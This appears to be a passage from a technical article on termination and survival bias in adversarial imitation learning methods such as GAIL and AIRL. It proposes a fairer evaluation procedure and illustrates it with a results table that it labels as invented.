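| Behavioural cloning | 1,953 | 3,446 | 2,243 | 283 | 2,512 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 3,010 | 2,671 | 294 | 2,643 |
| AIRL | −110 | 3,444 | 2,675 | 276 | 722 |
| Expert | 2,408 | 3,465 | 2,631 | 298 | 2,673 |

GAIL's results are good evidence of imitation, because episodes in this test do not end early and a constant reward would therefore teach an agent nothing. AIRL still failed on Ant and did badly on Walker2d, and termination bias cannot explain either result. Gleave and colleagues point out that the AIRL paper reported good results on a custom version of Ant and did not test Walker2d, so the algorithm may not suit these tasks.

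Behavioural cloning, which uses no learned reward, closed at least 83 per cent of the gap between random and expert performance on all five tasks. An adversarial method has to beat that before we can credit much of its performance to its reward.

Fixing the episode length also removes the information that an episode's ending provides. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) presents a method that learns to reach goals while avoiding failure, and its only safety signal is that a failure ends the episode. That signal was enough to improve both survival and success on navigation and walking tasks. The method accounts for the future steps that a failure removes, much as an absorbing state does.

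Fixed-length episodes have drawbacks. According to the imitation library's documentation, early endings speed up training by cutting steps in which the outcome is already settled. With a fixed length, a fallen Hopper may add 900 useless steps to every episode. More importantly, a fixed length removes the problem that most of these corrections are meant to solve, so a test that used only fixed lengths would make adding an absorbing state look worthless.

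The documentation allows episodes of varying length for studying the bias itself. It also allows them, if researchers disclose their use, when the ending is trivial and the behaviour is complex, such as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube without falling over.

### A test for a proposed correction

A fair test has to separate how long the agent stays in the episode, how closely it copies the expert, and how well the researchers tuned it, because a single score mixes all three. The following procedure would do that for any correction in the literature.

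1. Train agents on a constant positive reward and on a constant negative one. Whatever they score requires no demonstrations.
2. Run every method with early endings and again with a fixed episode length.
3. Include a task where staying in the episode helps, one where it hurts, and one with both right and wrong endings.
4. Report the average episode length of the agent and the expert beside each score.
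5. Remove the added term and change nothing else. Then put a constant in its place, equal to the term's average value per step.
6. Include human demonstrations, and state which recordings end in a real ending.
7. Let every method try the same number of random settings, and report all the final training runs, not the best of five.

The constant in step 5 matters because most of the added terms have an average well above or below zero. Closeness scores, guesses about a hidden code and squared penalties can all lengthen or shorten episodes regardless of the information they contain. If a constant works as well as the term, the information in the term was not needed.

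The useful quantity for step 2 is how much the term helps with early endings minus how much it helps without them. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made this calculation for a different technique, relabelling an agent's stored experience. Relabelling hurt performance on Hopper, by about 105 points more with early endings than without them (confidence interval 66 to 140). It also seriously hurt performance on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, which never end early. Early endings therefore made the problem worse but did not create it, which testing only one version of Hopper could not have shown.

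Episode lengths are easy to report and can answer questions that scores leave open. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank used the log-odds reward for GAIL because of the warnings about formulas with a fixed sign. They left out the absorbing state, which they considered important mainly for tasks that involve reaching a goal. GAIL scored 13 on Hopper, with very little variation between runs, while behavioural cloning scored 1,006. The agents probably fell at once, which would make this a clear case of termination bias, but the results don't include the episode lengths needed to confirm it.

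The number of runs matters because training often either works or fails completely. Suppose one method succeeds in 80 per cent of runs and another in 50 per cent. With three runs each, the better method has a 35 per cent chance of not having more successes than the other. That chance falls to 11 per cent with ten runs each and to below 1 per cent with 30, the number Orsini and colleagues used for their final comparison of regularisers.

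### Reading an invented result

A hypothetical paper claims that adding a closeness bonus, which averages 2 points per step, to the log-odds reward removes reward bias. The numbers below are invented. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the expert, and the average episode length is in brackets where it varies. The expert takes 1,000 steps on Hopper, 250 on a version of Lunar Lander that ends early only after a successful landing, and 10 on a gridworld with one right door and three wrong ones.

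| Reward | Hopper | Hopper, fixed length | Landing | Doors | Adroit door, human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant +2 | 0.35 (990) | 0.01 | 0.00 (1,000) | 0.00 (100) | 0.00 |
| Constant −2 | 0.00 (12) | 0.01 | 0.40 (600) | 0.27 (4) | 0.00 |
| Log-odds | 0.03 (20) | 0.90 | 0.85 (280) | 0.92 (11) | 0.50 |
| Log-odds plus 2 | 0.91 (970) | 0.90 | 0.18 (880) | 0.33 (72) | 0.51 |
| Log-odds plus bonus | 0.95 (985) | 0.91 | 0.20 (870) | 0.35 (70) | 0.72 |
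| Log-odds, absorbing state | 0.93 (975) | 0.90 | 0.88 (260) | 0.80 (12) | 0.50 |

Each score averages ten runs. The standard errors are about 0.03, except in the last column, where they are 0.10.

The bonus raises the Hopper score from 0.03 to 0.95 in the first column but adds just 0.01 at a fixed length, so nearly all of its benefit comes from keeping the robot in the episode. A plain constant of 2 does almost as well, which means that closeness to the demonstrations has little to do with the improvement. A paper that reported only the first column could still present the bonus as a great success.

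The bonus hurts performance on tasks the agent has to finish. On the landing task, the score drops from 0.85 to 0.20 and episodes become three times as long. On the door task, the agent wanders for 70 steps instead of opening the right door in about ten. The bonus has replaced a termination bias with a survival bias. The absorbing state fixes the problem on Hopper without hurting performance on the landing task, though performance drops somewhat on the door task.

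The controls also make some good scores less impressive. On the landing task, a constant penalty scores 0.40 without demonstrations. The log-odds reward scores 0.85, so only the remaining 0.45 clearly depends on the expert. On the door task, the constant penalty scores 0.27, about what an agent would get by opening the nearest door.

The bonus clearly outscores the constant only in the last column, 0.72 to 0.51. These episodes all last 200 steps, so their length can't explain the gap. But the difference is only 1.5 times its standard error, and it would take about 30 runs per method to tell whether it is real. If it is, the bonus helps with human data but has been described incorrectly. The next version to try would subtract 2 from the bonus and add an absorbing state.
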